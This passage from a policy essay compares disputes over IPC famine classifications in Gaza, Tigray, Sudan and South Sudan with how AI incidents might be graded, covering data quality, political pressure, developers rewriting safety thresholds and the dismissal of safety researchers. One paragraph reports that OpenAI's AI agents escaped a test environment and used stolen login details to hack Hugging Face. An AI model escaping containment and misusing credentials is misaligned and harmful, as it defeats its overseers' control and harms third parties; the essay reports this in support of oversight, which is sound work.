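The panel would have little to threaten developers with. The IPC can threaten to withdraw its logo because donors already trust it, but a new AI grade would lack that trust, and developers could ignore it. Regulators could give the grade some weight by accepting a reviewed grade as proof that a developer had met its reporting duty, and by questioning developers more closely if they refuse a review.

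## The Gaza classification of August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the Famine Review Committee classified Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, as in Famine with reasonable evidence. It was the fifth famine classification since the IPC began and the first in the Middle East, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*. Five days later Israel called the finding "deeply flawed" and asked the IPC to retract it, Reuters (2025) reported. The dispute exposed most of the method's weak points, because nobody had surveyed a representative sample of children or measured recent deaths, and two surveys of hunger disagreed.

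### What the analysts and the committee each concluded

A team from several agencies analysed the Gaza Strip between 30 July and 4 August. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) includes the team's conclusions for 1 July to 15 August alongside the Committee's.

| Governorate | Households in Phase 5, by the team's estimate | Team's classification | Committee's conclusion |
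|---|---|---|---|
| North Gaza | 40 percent | Phase 4, with a request for guidance | no classification, because the evidence was too thin |
| Gaza | 30 percent | at least Phase 4 | Famine with reasonable evidence |
| Deir al-Balah | 25 percent | Phase 4 | Phase 4 |
| Khan Younis | 20 percent | Phase 4 | Phase 4 |

All four governorates had at least 20 percent of households in Phase 5, so the food criterion alone would have put all of them in Famine. The committee did not classify Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis as Famine because malnutrition there was still below the cut-off, although it expected both to reach famine by the end of September.

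The team classified Gaza Governorate as "at least" Phase 4 because it could not reach a conclusion about deaths, and it left that question to the committee. The committee therefore made the decisive judgement itself, and nobody else reviewed it. The committee's report is unclear about who made the judgement, because its table shows the team at Phase 4 or above, but its text says that the committee found the team's Famine classification plausible.

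Reuters reported that 514,000 people were experiencing famine, which matches the number in Catastrophe across three governorates. Based on the committee's population shares, about 945,000 people lived in Gaza Governorate, the only area classified as Famine, and about 280,000 of them were in Catastrophe.

### The evidence for each outcome

There was no direct evidence on recent deaths, so even a finding of Famine with reasonable evidence needed clear evidence on both food and malnutrition.

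For food, the committee relied mainly on a July telephone survey of 504 households in the governorate. It found that 36 percent had a Household Hunger Scale score of 5 or 6, which fits Phase 5. No food had entered the Strip between 2 March and 19 May, and the committee estimated that later supplies had stayed below the 62,000 tonnes a month needed to feed everyone.

The only malnutrition data came from health workers measuring children's arms at clinics, feeding programmes and similar sites. The committee concluded that the malnutrition rate among children in the governorate had passed 15 percent and was doubling about every four weeks. It also found very high malnutrition among pregnant and breastfeeding women, which in its experience usually accompanies Phase 5 levels in children.

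The committee's evidence on deaths was a set of surveys that had ended months earlier and a count from Gaza's health ministry. By 15 August the ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition, 107 of them children, and was reporting about six a day. The committee argued that many people were dying at home, or of wounds that hunger had stopped from healing, and inferred that the death rate had passed the famine cut-off.

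### The 15 percent cut-off

Israel's foreign ministry wrongly accused the IPC of changing its rules to find a famine. The IPC manual has allowed arm measurements since 2019, and famine specialist Alex de Waal told the BBC that the process and thresholds had not changed. But the IPC's public fact sheet on famine gave no arm cut-off, so anyone who had read only the fact sheet would have expected a 30 percent cut-off. The JC quoted the IPC as explaining that the fact sheet is an educational product and that the difference between the measures is very technical.

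A better objection is that a 15 percent malnutrition rate measured by arm circumference may not be equivalent to a 30 percent rate measured by weight-for-height. *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025) raises this objection. It is the Israeli government's detailed critique, published on 11 September by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the defence body that coordinates the entry of aid into Gaza.

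Both sides used a 2019 analysis by Leidman and colleagues of 882 surveys that had measured children by both weight-for-height and arm circumference. Nine of those surveys came from the Middle East. To convert the 30 percent weight-for-height cut-off into an arm cut-off, it is divided by the ratio of the weight-for-height rate to the arm rate. The IPC had put the arm rate in Gaza Governorate at 16.4 percent in late July, so whether it met the cut-off depends on which ratio is used.

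| Ratio | How it was reached | Equivalent arm cut-off | Is 16.4 percent above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | the committee's figure, from the median rates of the nine surveys | 15.8 percent | yes |
| 1.85 | the same calculation, as the Israeli critique gives it | 16.2 percent | just |
| 1.6 | the median of the country ratios worldwide | 18.8 percent | no |
| 1.3 | Jordan, the middle value of the three countries in the region | 23.1 percent | no |

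A malnutrition rate of 16.4 percent by arm circumference corresponds to 31 percent by weight-for-height if the ratio between the two is 1.9, which is in the Famine range. If the ratio is 1.3, it corresponds to 21 percent, which is in the Emergency range.

Neither ratio is reliable. The 1.9 comes from median rates of 2.28 and 1.23 percent, in places where few children were malnourished, and the relationship could be quite different where a fifth or a third of children are. The same doubt applies to Jordan's ratio. Yemen's ratio was 1.33, and Iraq's was 0.68, which would put the cut-off at 44 percent.

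In December 2025 the IPC Famine Review Committee defended its ratio of 1.9 and listed other ways to calculate it, such as taking the median of the individual survey ratios. It said the results could vary but published only the 1.9 figure.

The committee also pointed out that it had used the 15 percent cut-off in all its Gaza reviews since March 2024, when arm data first became available. In four of five reviews over two years, it had not classified malnutrition in Phase 5. This is good evidence that it didn't choose the cut-off to produce a famine classification in August 2025, but it doesn't show that the cut-off was right.

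COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also counted how many of the 882 surveys passed each cut-off. Fifteen passed 30 percent by weight-for-height, and 95 passed 15 percent by arm circumference. COGAT and the ministry concluded that the arm cut-off makes famine far too easy to declare. Both the manual and the committee's main text treat 15 percent by arm circumference as the start of a range that covers Phases 4 and 5, so passing it isn't enough for Phase 5. However, an annex to the committee's report calls 15 percent the famine threshold, so the critics had some reason to treat it as one.

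The dispute was about rules. Both sides could accept every arm measurement and still disagree about the phase, because the manual has analysts decide between Emergency and Famine based on their reading of local conditions.

### Which children the screeners measured

The figure of 16.4 percent was itself in doubt. Later figures for the governorate differ widely.

| Period in 2025 | Children malnourished by arm measurement | Where the figure comes from |
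|---|---|---|
| late July | 16.4 percent | the IPC's August publications |
| all of July | 12.2 percent | data of 8 August from the Nutrition Cluster, which coordinates the agencies that screen children |
| all of July | 11.9 percent | the Nutrition Cluster's later data |
| all of August | 11.8 percent | the Nutrition Cluster's later data |
| mid-August | nearly 30 percent | a study led by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees |

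The later cluster figures appear in *Updated Gaza data shows famine claims likely inflated by UN-backed monitor* (Sharon, 2025), and the UNRWA study appears in a UN notice (2025).

A malnutrition rate that is rising fast can average below 15 percent over a month and still end the month above it. If malnutrition doubled every four weeks and averaged 11.9 percent over July, it would have reached about 17 percent by 31 July. At that pace, it would have averaged about 26 percent over August. The cluster's 11.8 percent suggests that the rise had stopped or had never been so steep, while UNRWA's figure suggests that it continued, so the two figures can't both be accurate for the children of Gaza City.

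Critics also asked which dataset the committee had used. The annex to its report covered about 7,500 children, while the cluster's data of 8 August covered more than 15,700. On 30 August the IPC explained that the committee had also used data supplied on 12 August, which readers of the original report had not seen. COGAT and the ministry found several faults in this dataset:

- It included a sample of only 12 children, although IPC rules require at least 200. Israel National News gives the malnutrition rate in that sample as 91.7 percent.
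- The averages appeared not to be adjusted for age, which raises the rate if screeners measure too many children under two.
- Some results had moved between the first and second halves of July, which made the increase look steeper.

The Israeli critique describes these faults as "bordering on outright fraud". The committee gave a more ordinary explanation in December, saying that agencies upload records late, the cluster cleans them continuously, and each analysis uses whatever is in the database on a given day. The committee had also asked for the data in half-months, while the cluster normally publishes whole months. Late uploading could explain why older results turned up after newer ones, but it doesn't explain a sample of 12.

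The committee called the differences minor and said they had not significantly changed the results. That is hard to accept when one figure is above the cut-off and another is below it. The dispute was about data, and someone with the individual records and their collection dates could largely settle it.

Even a complete dataset would not show whether the screened children were typical. COGAT and the ministry objected that many of the sites were hospitals or clinics, which attract sick children, and that IPC guidance from June 2025 excludes health facilities as monitoring sites. They say the IPC replied in August that it considered these community screenings, held near hospitals because people gathered there.

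The committee thinks screening probably undercounts malnutrition, because screeners look for new cases and leave out children already in treatment. If 100 of 1,000 children are in treatment and screeners find 108 malnourished children among the other 900, they report 12 percent, but the true rate is 208 in 1,000, or about 21 percent. Many of the screened children were also receiving extra food that others lacked. The committee accepts that parents of thin children may be more likely to bring them for screening, which would push the rate up. Nobody measured either effect, so the committee's conclusion that the undercount was larger is a judgement.

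### Two surveys of the same hunger

The committee had a second food survey from July, covering 350 households in the governorate. Only 12 percent of those households had scores that fit Phase 5, below the 20 percent needed for famine. In the survey the committee relied on, the figure was 36 percent.

An annex gives both surveys the highest reliability score, R2. The main text says the classification relied primarily on the survey with the higher figure but doesn't mention the other survey's 12 percent. Israeli officials called this concealment. The annex does explain the choice: the preferred survey had run continuously since late 2023, covered more indicators, and gave more internally consistent results.

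A gap of 24 points between samples of this size is far too large to be chance, so the surveys must have differed in whom they reached or how they asked. Translation may be one cause, since the committee asked the organisations to check that their Arabic versions of the hunger questions matched. It also asked them to find out why the hunger scores and diet scores diverged.

Pooling the two samples gives about 26 percent, not far from the team's estimate of 30, so the food indicator was probably above its 20 percent cut-off even if the lower survey deserved equal weight. The committee would have had a stronger case if it had printed both figures side by side and made that argument itself.

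COGAT and the ministry also calculated that the food entering Gaza in July provided 2,106 kilocalories per person per day, enough on average for an adult, and showed that prices fell sharply from late July. The committee had mentioned a fall in the price of flour but gave more space to the earlier rises. The calorie figure is an average, so it does not measure how evenly the food was shared, and UN records showed that people or armed groups intercepted much of the UN's food on the way.

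### The missing deaths

A death rate of 2 per 10,000 a day in a governorate of 945,000 people means about 189 deaths a day, not counting deaths from injuries. The health ministry was reporting six deaths a day from malnutrition for the whole Strip, but the famine cut-off also counts deaths from other causes, such as infections and untreated diabetes. At the World Bank's rate for normal times, which Sharon cites as 0.1 per 10,000, the governorate would have had about nine deaths a day. For the committee to be right, about 180 extra people a day must have been dying there, most of them unrecorded.

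That is possible in a place where hospitals and death registration had collapsed, but nobody has shown it. The older surveys give it little support. MSF, the medical charity, found 0.41 deaths per 10,000 people a day among its staff and their families between October 2023 and March 2025. The committee also cited research that put the rate at about 1 per 10,000 a day up to January 2025, but that figure included people killed in the fighting.

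One of the surveys behind that figure was formally published in February 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) describes it as the first independent population survey of deaths in the Gaza Strip. Palestinian pollsters visited 2,000 households over seven days from 30 December 2024, and the researchers estimated that 3 to 4 percent of the population had died violently. Newser's *Gaza Deaths Exceed Health Ministry Estimate* reports that they also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, about 8,530 more than would normally have occurred. Over 15 months, in a population of about 2.2 million, 16,300 deaths is a rate of 0.16 per 10,000 people a day.

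The survey ended almost six months before the period the committee classified, so it can't confirm or refute the famine. It is more relevant to the warning of March 2024, when the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) called famine in the north "projected and imminent". A rate of 0.16 across the Strip gives no sign that mass deaths followed, although an average over 15 months could hide a short rise in one area.

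The survey also shows that pollsters could work in Gaza during the war. Israeli officials say nobody asked them to help with a mortality survey. The committee says aid agencies planned a full household survey during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out.

The critique draws a useful comparison with Somalia in 2022, where a survey found 1.69 deaths per 10,000 people a day and a weight-for-height malnutrition rate of 24.9 percent. Both figures were below the famine cut-offs, and late that year the committee declined to endorse a famine classification. In Gaza nobody had measured deaths, so the committee could infer that they had passed the cut-off. The rules allow this so that nobody can block a finding by keeping surveyors out, but a place with good data can then find it harder to qualify than a place with none.

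### Who could be trusted

COGAT and the ministry also argued that two of the people who worked on the review could not judge the evidence fairly, and reproduced social media posts from October 2023 in which both had accused Israel of genocide. One of the two was a new member taking part as an introduction to the work.

The disputed figures can be checked without knowing who produced them or what those people think about the war. But much of this classification depended on expert judgement, especially about deaths, and readers have to trust the people who make such judgements. The committee's terms of reference ask for members who are neutral to the outcome, but in practice the test seems to be whether they took part in the original analysis. The new member also had a clearer conflict of interest, as the lead author of a study on undercounted deaths that the report cites.

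The critics had a stake in the findings. Israel was a party to the war, and the report blamed the famine on restrictions that Israel largely controlled. The IPC kept the warring parties out of the analysis to stay neutral, but Israel said excluding them made the result one-sided.

Better data might not end this part of the dispute. In July 2026 the IPC reported that conditions had improved since the famine but were still at crisis levels, according to AP's *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026) adds that child malnutrition had fallen significantly after supplies increased under the ceasefire of October 2025. COGAT rejected that analysis too, again citing its methodology, according to Halabi's *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* (2026).

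### Rules to settle before a dispute

An AI company that disagrees with a grade will look for the same weaknesses. A scale for AI incidents could remove some of them in advance.

The graders should freeze the dataset on the day they decide and publish it with the grade. They can't publish logs of private conversations, but they could list how many records came from each source, when the source collected them and what it left out. An independent body could keep a sealed copy. If a later version changed the grade, the graders would have to publish both grades and explain the difference.

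Designers of AI incident scales should also choose substitute measures in advance and test them while the preferred measure is still available. Suppose a scale triggers action when the developer's logs show that 0.5 percent of a product's users suffer severe harm, and a survey of users is the substitute. Suppose also that, in trials on several products, surveys find between 1.2 and 2 times as many cases as logs do. The survey equivalent of 0.5 percent would then be somewhere between 0.6 and 1 percent. A survey result below 0.6 percent would be under the threshold, and one above 1 percent would be over it. Anything between would be "undetermined", and the developer would have to hand over its logs.

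Under the same rule, any malnutrition rate in Gaza between about 16 and 23 percent, measured by arm circumference, would have been classed as undetermined. The committee could still have said on other grounds that famine was likely, but it would have had to acknowledge that the malnutrition rate was inconclusive.

Reviewers should declare any public statements they have made about the company and any of their own studies that are in the evidence, and nobody should assess their own study. The company and the people harmed could object to a reviewer before the review starts, and someone outside the panel would rule on the objections. A reasonable rule would exclude only people who had already publicly judged the case itself, because excluding everyone with a published opinion would leave few experts on any prominent AI company.

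If the panel raises a grade above what the analysts proposed, a second group should check the change before publication. In Gaza, the committee decided the question of deaths by itself. A check by two or three other specialists might have taken only a few days, and the committee could have issued an urgent alert in the meantime.

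## Political pressure on the level that is announced

Israel disputed the Gaza classification after it was published. Other governments have intervened before publication by keeping surveyors away, suspending the analysis or changing the figures. Maxwell and Hailey (2020), in *The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies*, studied this kind of pressure in Somalia, South Sudan, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Yemen and Kenya. Their team interviewed 339 people who produce or use hunger data and found that the politics became more difficult as an analysis came closer to a finding of famine. Governments take the word "famine" to mean that they have failed to govern, and donors and aid agencies take it to mean that their response has failed.

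The study depends on what people were willing to tell an interviewer. No serving Ethiopian official replied to the team's requests, and Yemen refused the team visas. Maxwell has inside knowledge of the system because he sits on the Famine Review Committee, according to Reuters' *A Fatal Delay*.

### Keeping the evidence out

People who want to keep a crisis from being called a famine can interfere with the collection of data on deaths. Maxwell and Hailey report that political pressure stopped people from collecting these data in South Sudan, while in Nigeria the pressure was to collect them so hastily that they would be too weak to use. The reasonable-evidence label makes such interference less effective because it doesn't require direct data on deaths.

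Ethiopia went further during the war in its northern Tigray region. In June 2021 analysts estimated that 353,000 people in the area were in Catastrophe, the highest number since the Somali famine of 2011. *Some 350,000 people in Ethiopia's Tigray in famine* (Paravicini and Nichols, 2021) reported, from the notes of a UN meeting, that the government was disputing the figures before they came out. The IPC published them anyway in *5.5 million people in Tigray and neighbouring zones of Afar and Amhara* (2021), which it labelled a "global product", with a disclaimer that the government had not endorsed it. In July the Famine Review Committee confirmed a risk of Famine, according to Food Security Portal's *Ethiopia* (2021).

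Alex de Waal writes for the World Peace Foundation that the government then prevented any further data gathering so that it could treat the absence of evidence as evidence that there was no famine. He adds that it later dismantled the IPC system in the country. He cites an estimate of about 518,000 civilian deaths in Tigray by the end of 2022, with a range from 311,000 to 808,000, and 60 percent of them attributed to famine. The toll is hotly disputed, partly because so few people could collect data. Researchers writing in allAfrica's *Ethiopia* also blame government restrictions on data, along with blind spots in the monitoring systems, for hiding the scale of the war.

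In June 2021 the IPC was able to use its right to publish without a government's consent, and its map key had a symbol for places where limited access made evidence scarce. But neither could replace the missing surveys. The last projection in that analysis ended in September 2021, 15 months before the end of the period that the death estimate covers.

Mark Lowcock, the UN's aid chief until June 2021, later said the only reason nobody declared a famine was that the Ethiopian authorities had slowed the system down (Jerving, 2022). The published figures make this less certain. Analysts put no more than 10 percent of people in Catastrophe in any area, half the share needed for famine. They gave that same 10 percent estimate for one part of central Tigray where 44 percent of households had very severe scores on the Household Hunger Scale. IPC rules let a team settle well below one indicator if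 the other evidence supports it. Outsiders cannot tell whether other evidence justified the lower estimate here or whether the team feared the government's reaction.

Analysts also have to decide how to map places they can't enter, and Maxwell and Hailey found no standard practice. In South Sudan, analysts usually coloured these areas grey. In Yemen, they gave them the same phase as neighbouring areas, which probably made them look better off than they were, because aid reached the neighbours. In Nigeria, some analysts wanted to leave them blank, but the choice of colour became disputed because the blank areas would have shown how much territory the government did not control.

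### Sudan leaves the system

Sudan's government has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. A government-led national working group was still classifying areas in 2024, when the first famine findings came.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| late June | the government-led process found 14 areas at risk of famine |
| 1 August | the Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in North Darfur |
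| October | the government temporarily stopped the working group's analysis |
| 23 December | the agriculture minister wrote to suspend Sudan's participation in the IPC |
| 24 December | the IPC published findings of famine in five areas |

The army had a reason to resist a famine finding, because it could have strengthened the case for a UN Security Council resolution letting aid agencies cross the border without the army's consent, as a 2014 resolution did for Syria. The army feared losing the authority to control its borders, according to a Reuters explainer carried by the radio station WDEZ.

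The committee was able to reach its August finding because the government was not the only source of analysis. According to ReliefWeb's *Famine in Sudan*, the committee reviewed work by FEWS NET alongside the working group's. It also used satellite images, which checkpoints cannot block, as indirect evidence of deaths. In TimesLIVE's *Global food monitor says famine has taken hold in Sudan's Darfur* (2024), Reuters describes 14 burial grounds in Darfur that had expanded rapidly. One cemetery in Zamzam grew 50 percent faster between 28 March and 3 May than in the previous three and a half months.

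When the working group resumed after the October halt, it stopped short of finding famine. The committee said the group had left out key malnutrition data, according to CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading*. Reuters' *Exclusive-Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024) made public the minister's letter, which came the day before the new findings and did not delay them.

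JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024) reports that the government called the analysis speculative, complained of a lack of field data and said the IPC should have consulted its team first. The government also doubted that the IPC could collect data in territory held by the RSF. That doubt was reasonable, since fighting and checkpoints had made many places unreachable, and the data that analysts did get sometimes fell below IPC standards. But Reuters also found that the government had obstructed the work and delayed the Zamzam finding by months, which weakens its complaint about the lack of field data.

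The IPC's safeguards ensured that its findings were published, but not quickly. The IPC has continued to publish. In May 2026 an IPC analysis put 19.5 million people in Sudan in Crisis or worse, according to the World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). The IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), an alert from October, draws on nutrition surveys carried out since January, so survey teams were still reaching parts of Darfur.

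The government has continued to object. Al-Shorouk's *الخرطوم* (2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 it said there was no famine and regretted that others were politicising the crisis. In November General Abdel Fattah Al-Burhan, who leads the army and the governing council, called rumours of famine part of the war and asked national media to counter them. The headline of allAfrica's *Soudan* (2026), which carries the state news agency's account, gives a cereal harvest of 5.25 million tonnes. Even a good national harvest doesn't show that people in a besieged town can get any of the food.

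### Pressure inside the working group

A government can also stay in the process and influence the numbers. In the South Sudan dispute of 2020, the government published a far lower count of people in Catastrophe than the IPC did. Maxwell and Hailey, who finished their interviews before then, show that the practice was older. Ministers had to approve any analysis of famine or extreme hunger, and the agriculture minister quashed at least one report. The government dismissed technical staff who had worked on a famine declaration, and reinstated them only after other government bodies intervened. In South Sudan and Yemen, the authorities deleted results that showed people in Phase 5.

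Most pressure is harder to see. Maxwell and Hailey describe a "Goldilocks" result, usually Phase 4, which is severe enough to keep aid money coming but avoids the word "famine". Analysts who need travel permits, funding and their own safety may settle on it without being ordered to. If the whole team agrees on Phase 4, there is no disagreement to trigger a review.

Such a compromise can leave a statistical trace. For example, a district might have 10 percent of its people in Phase 1, 20 percent in Phase 2, 30 percent in Phase 3, 40 percent in Phase 4 and nobody in Phase 5. It is very unlikely that the share would rise with each phase and then drop to zero. Aid would have to reach exactly the worst-off households, and Maxwell and Hailey say that it does not in South Sudan. They found this pattern in 6 or 7 percent of nearly 700 county results there, and in 158 of 330 districts in one 2018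 analysis of Yemen. The pattern can't prove tampering in any one district, but it is hard to explain without tampering when it appears in nearly half of a country's districts.

The outside review brought out the higher figure in South Sudan in 2020, although the rules left unclear whose figure was final. Analysts who disagree with a comfortable consensus also have little support under the rules, and Maxwell and Hailey want a formal route for minority reports. Their example is from Nigeria in 2016, when the army recaptured the towns of Bama and Banki from the armed group Boko Haram. Collecting data that met the standard took four to six weeks, and by then aid had improved conditions. The official analysis, under a West African system closely related to the IPC, found no famine. FEWS NET re-examined the first rough assessments and concluded that famine had probably occurred.

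### A funder and the warning about North Gaza

FEWS NET could do that because it works outside the consensus, but it depended on one funder, the US Agency for International Development (USAID). In November 2024, FEWS NET warned in *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* of famine if food supplies remained blocked. On 23 December it issued a stronger alert, judging it highly likely that food consumption and malnutrition had already passed the famine cut-offs, Common Dreams reported.

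Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, publicly called FEWS NET's famine alert irresponsible, and FEWS NET took it down hours later. A USAID spokesperson told Jewish Insider (2024) that the reason was inaccurate population data. USAID confirmed that it had asked for the withdrawal, according to PBS's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*.

The complaint about the population figure could have been right. Thousands of people had fled North Gaza in the preceding weeks, and analysts estimate what each person gets by dividing the food supply by the number of people. But a mistaken population figure calls for a corrected alert that notes the change. Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, objected that the withdrawal defeated the purpose of having experts whose judgement is independent of politics.

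The IPC's Famine Review Committee could have tested the December alert, as it had tested an earlier FEWS NET analysis of northern Gaza in May, and that would have been a better remedy. Instead, the agency that paid for the alert asked for its removal on behalf of the government of Israel's closest ally, so readers could not tell whether it was removed because of its data or for diplomatic reasons.

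The following month the new US administration froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET went offline. The freeze covered most US aid, so it was not a punishment for one alert, but it removed the main outside check on working groups for months. By 2026 FEWS NET was publishing again, including warnings about Baidoa. The IPC, which had several funders, kept working.

### Pressure for a higher level

"There is famine now in Tigray," Lowcock said on the day the IPC released its analysis in June 2021, although the IPC had not classified any area as in Famine. The UN's own statement said only that people were on the brink of it. The Algemeiner's headline, *About 350,000 People in Ethiopia’s Tigray in Famine* (2021), described people in Catastrophe as people in famine. The IPC kept its map at Emergency, so the safeguard protected the classification but did little for public understanding. If the later death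 estimates are anywhere near right, Lowcock may have been closer to the truth than the map was.

Officials and aid agencies can have material reasons to overstate need. In Ethiopia, local officials inflated the number of people in need because they expected their superiors to cut it. Some analysts and donors there kept two sets of figures, the official ones and their own private best estimates. Aid agencies' budgets also depend on the figures, although Maxwell and Hailey found a general sensitivity about figures more often than flagrant manipulation.

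Donors may push the other way. After spending more than a billion dollars on Somalia in 2017, they strongly expected the next analysis to show a major improvement. In Nigeria, agencies faced pressure both ways, because donors would question the response if the results did not improve and might scale it back if they improved too much.

Maxwell and Hailey argue that the IPC's rules guard better against announcing a false famine than against missing a real one, although a missed famine leads to more deaths. They want the IPC to agree on wording for cases where famine is probable but the data are too poor to classify. The reasonable-evidence label partly serves this purpose.

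### Developers that grade themselves

An AI developer can apply pressure at almost all of these points without having to persuade anyone, because it holds the data, grades its own incidents and benefits from a low rating.

A developer can still be open about an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI was more open than Sudan or Ethiopia, but it chose to invite METR, and no rule would have given METR access otherwise.

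The people who do the grading also work for the company. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for each risk all reported to the head of safety. The two accounts largely agree on who does what, but differ on whether a separate team still exists that could object to a release. TNW (2026) also lists three earlier safety teams that OpenAI closed between May 2024 and February 2026. Reorganisations don't prove that anyone lowered a rating, but an outsider relying on a developer's grade would want to know who could have contested it.

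### Companies that rewrite their thresholds

An AI developer can change its own severity cut-offs, whereas a host government can only dispute those of the IPC. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities and had four risk levels. The April 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion and kept only the top two levels. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, noted that the new version came out shortly after the newsletter had contacted OpenAI for comment, though the timing may be a coincidence.

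Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In the February 2026 revision, that commitment is no longer unconditional.

Some rewriting is healthy, because tests improve and a threshold that made sense for one generation of models may be meaningless for the next. The IPC has revised its manual several times and renamed its labels, but its partners make these changes for all countries at once, and no single country can loosen the rules while its own case is pending. The IPC also has no equivalent of the rival clause, since such a rule would let a district leave Emergency because the next district had stopped reporting.

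### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) includes both sides' accounts.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, without giving further details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies this and says the dismissals "were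 not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the firings were justified, because OpenAI has not published what it thinks the researchers disclosed. A company may legitimately discipline staff who leak secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, which seems right. The rules for such work were either unclear or understood by only one side.

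Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the three researchers fear a chilling effect on other staff. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an employee who is unsure what may go to an evaluator will probably send less. Hunger analysts censored themselves in the same way, avoiding sensitive topics and no longer pressing for access. The evaluator would have less information and no way of knowing what was missing.

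### Reasons to overstate AI danger

Pressure could also push AI grades up. A developer that warns of its model's alarming abilities advertises how powerful the model is, and may win support for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A severe grade could also benefit a developer's rivals, claimants in lawsuits, campaign groups, and evaluators whose funding depends on concern about AI. These motives alone don't show that anyone has inflated a grade.

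Exaggeration can happen without a motive. The OECD's monitor logged the Preparedness story as *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), with a summary written by a language model. The entry presents the team's dissolution as fact, though OpenAI disputed this two days later. Automated monitoring is valuable because a company can't block it, but it repeats whatever the press has reported.

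The Famine Review Committee held the grade down in Somalia in late 2022, and a review panel on AI incidents has to be willing to do the same. If it only ever raised grades, it would soon look like an advocacy group.

### Which safeguards would transfer

The right of others to start a review has the best record against political pressure. It led to the Zamzam finding and the higher figure in South Sudan. But in both cases the reviewers had evidence that the government did not control. In Tigray they had little such evidence and could conclude only that there was a risk of Famine. For AI, a right to start a review would be nearly useless without a right to see the developer's records.

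Pre-committed rules would address the problem of developers rewriting their thresholds. A developer could still change its policy, but each model would be judged under the version in force when its testing began. For a year after any change, the developer would publish results under both the old and new versions, so readers could see which models had passed only because the thresholds had changed.

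A label for denied access is easy to add, and it carries over well to AI incidents if graders avoid the mistake made in Yemen. A model whose developer shares nothing should not get the good grade of a similar model whose developer shares everything. Ethiopia shows the other limit, since a government that doesn't mind a blank map can leave it blank for years. The label therefore needs a consequence that grows the longer access is denied. After 90 days without records, for example, a regulator could decide whether to inspect the developer as if the plausible worst outcome had occurred, while the public grade stayed "undetermined".

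Protection for staff is the hardest part to borrow from the IPC, which has little of it. The South Sudanese analysts got their jobs back only because other parts of the government stepped in. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR. Before any investigation, a developer and its evaluator could agree in writing on what staff may share and name an outside arbiter for disputes. Korbak's case would then have depended on terms that both sides had signed.

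Regulators could also look for the Yemen pattern in developers' own ratings. Suppose that across the industry one in ten incidents rated 3 or worse is rated 4 or 5. If one developer reports 60 such incidents and rates every one of them 3, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2 percent. The developer might be safer, or its incidents might share a cause and so not be independent. The calculation also wouldn't detect the problem if every developer understated its ratings in the same way. But regulators could run it without access to private records, and use the result to decide whose files to request first.

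## What follows when a level is assigned

An IPC phase comes with a response objective, which describes what aid is meant to achieve, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. Governments and developers still press for a lower level because they fear the consequences of a higher one.

| Phase | Response objective |
|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | build resilience and reduce the risk of disasters |
| 2 Stressed | reduce the risk of disasters and protect livelihoods |
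| 3 Crisis | protect livelihoods and reduce gaps in food consumption |
| 4 Emergency | save lives and livelihoods |
| 5 Catastrophe or Famine | prevent or reverse widespread death and the total collapse of livelihoods |

The call for *urgent* action starts at Phase 3, two levels below the top. According to the IPC manual, planners use the phase to decide what to aim for and the number of people affected to decide how large the response should be. They then weigh cost, security and transport before choosing a form of aid, such as cash or grain. They may also do nothing, since a classification is "not a guarantee that the requisite action will follow".

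### Donors who wait for Phase 5

FSIN's *Global Report on Food Crises 2023* (2023) criticizes donors for too often waiting for a Famine classification before raising more money. The IPC manual describes any response at that stage as late, because many people will already have died.

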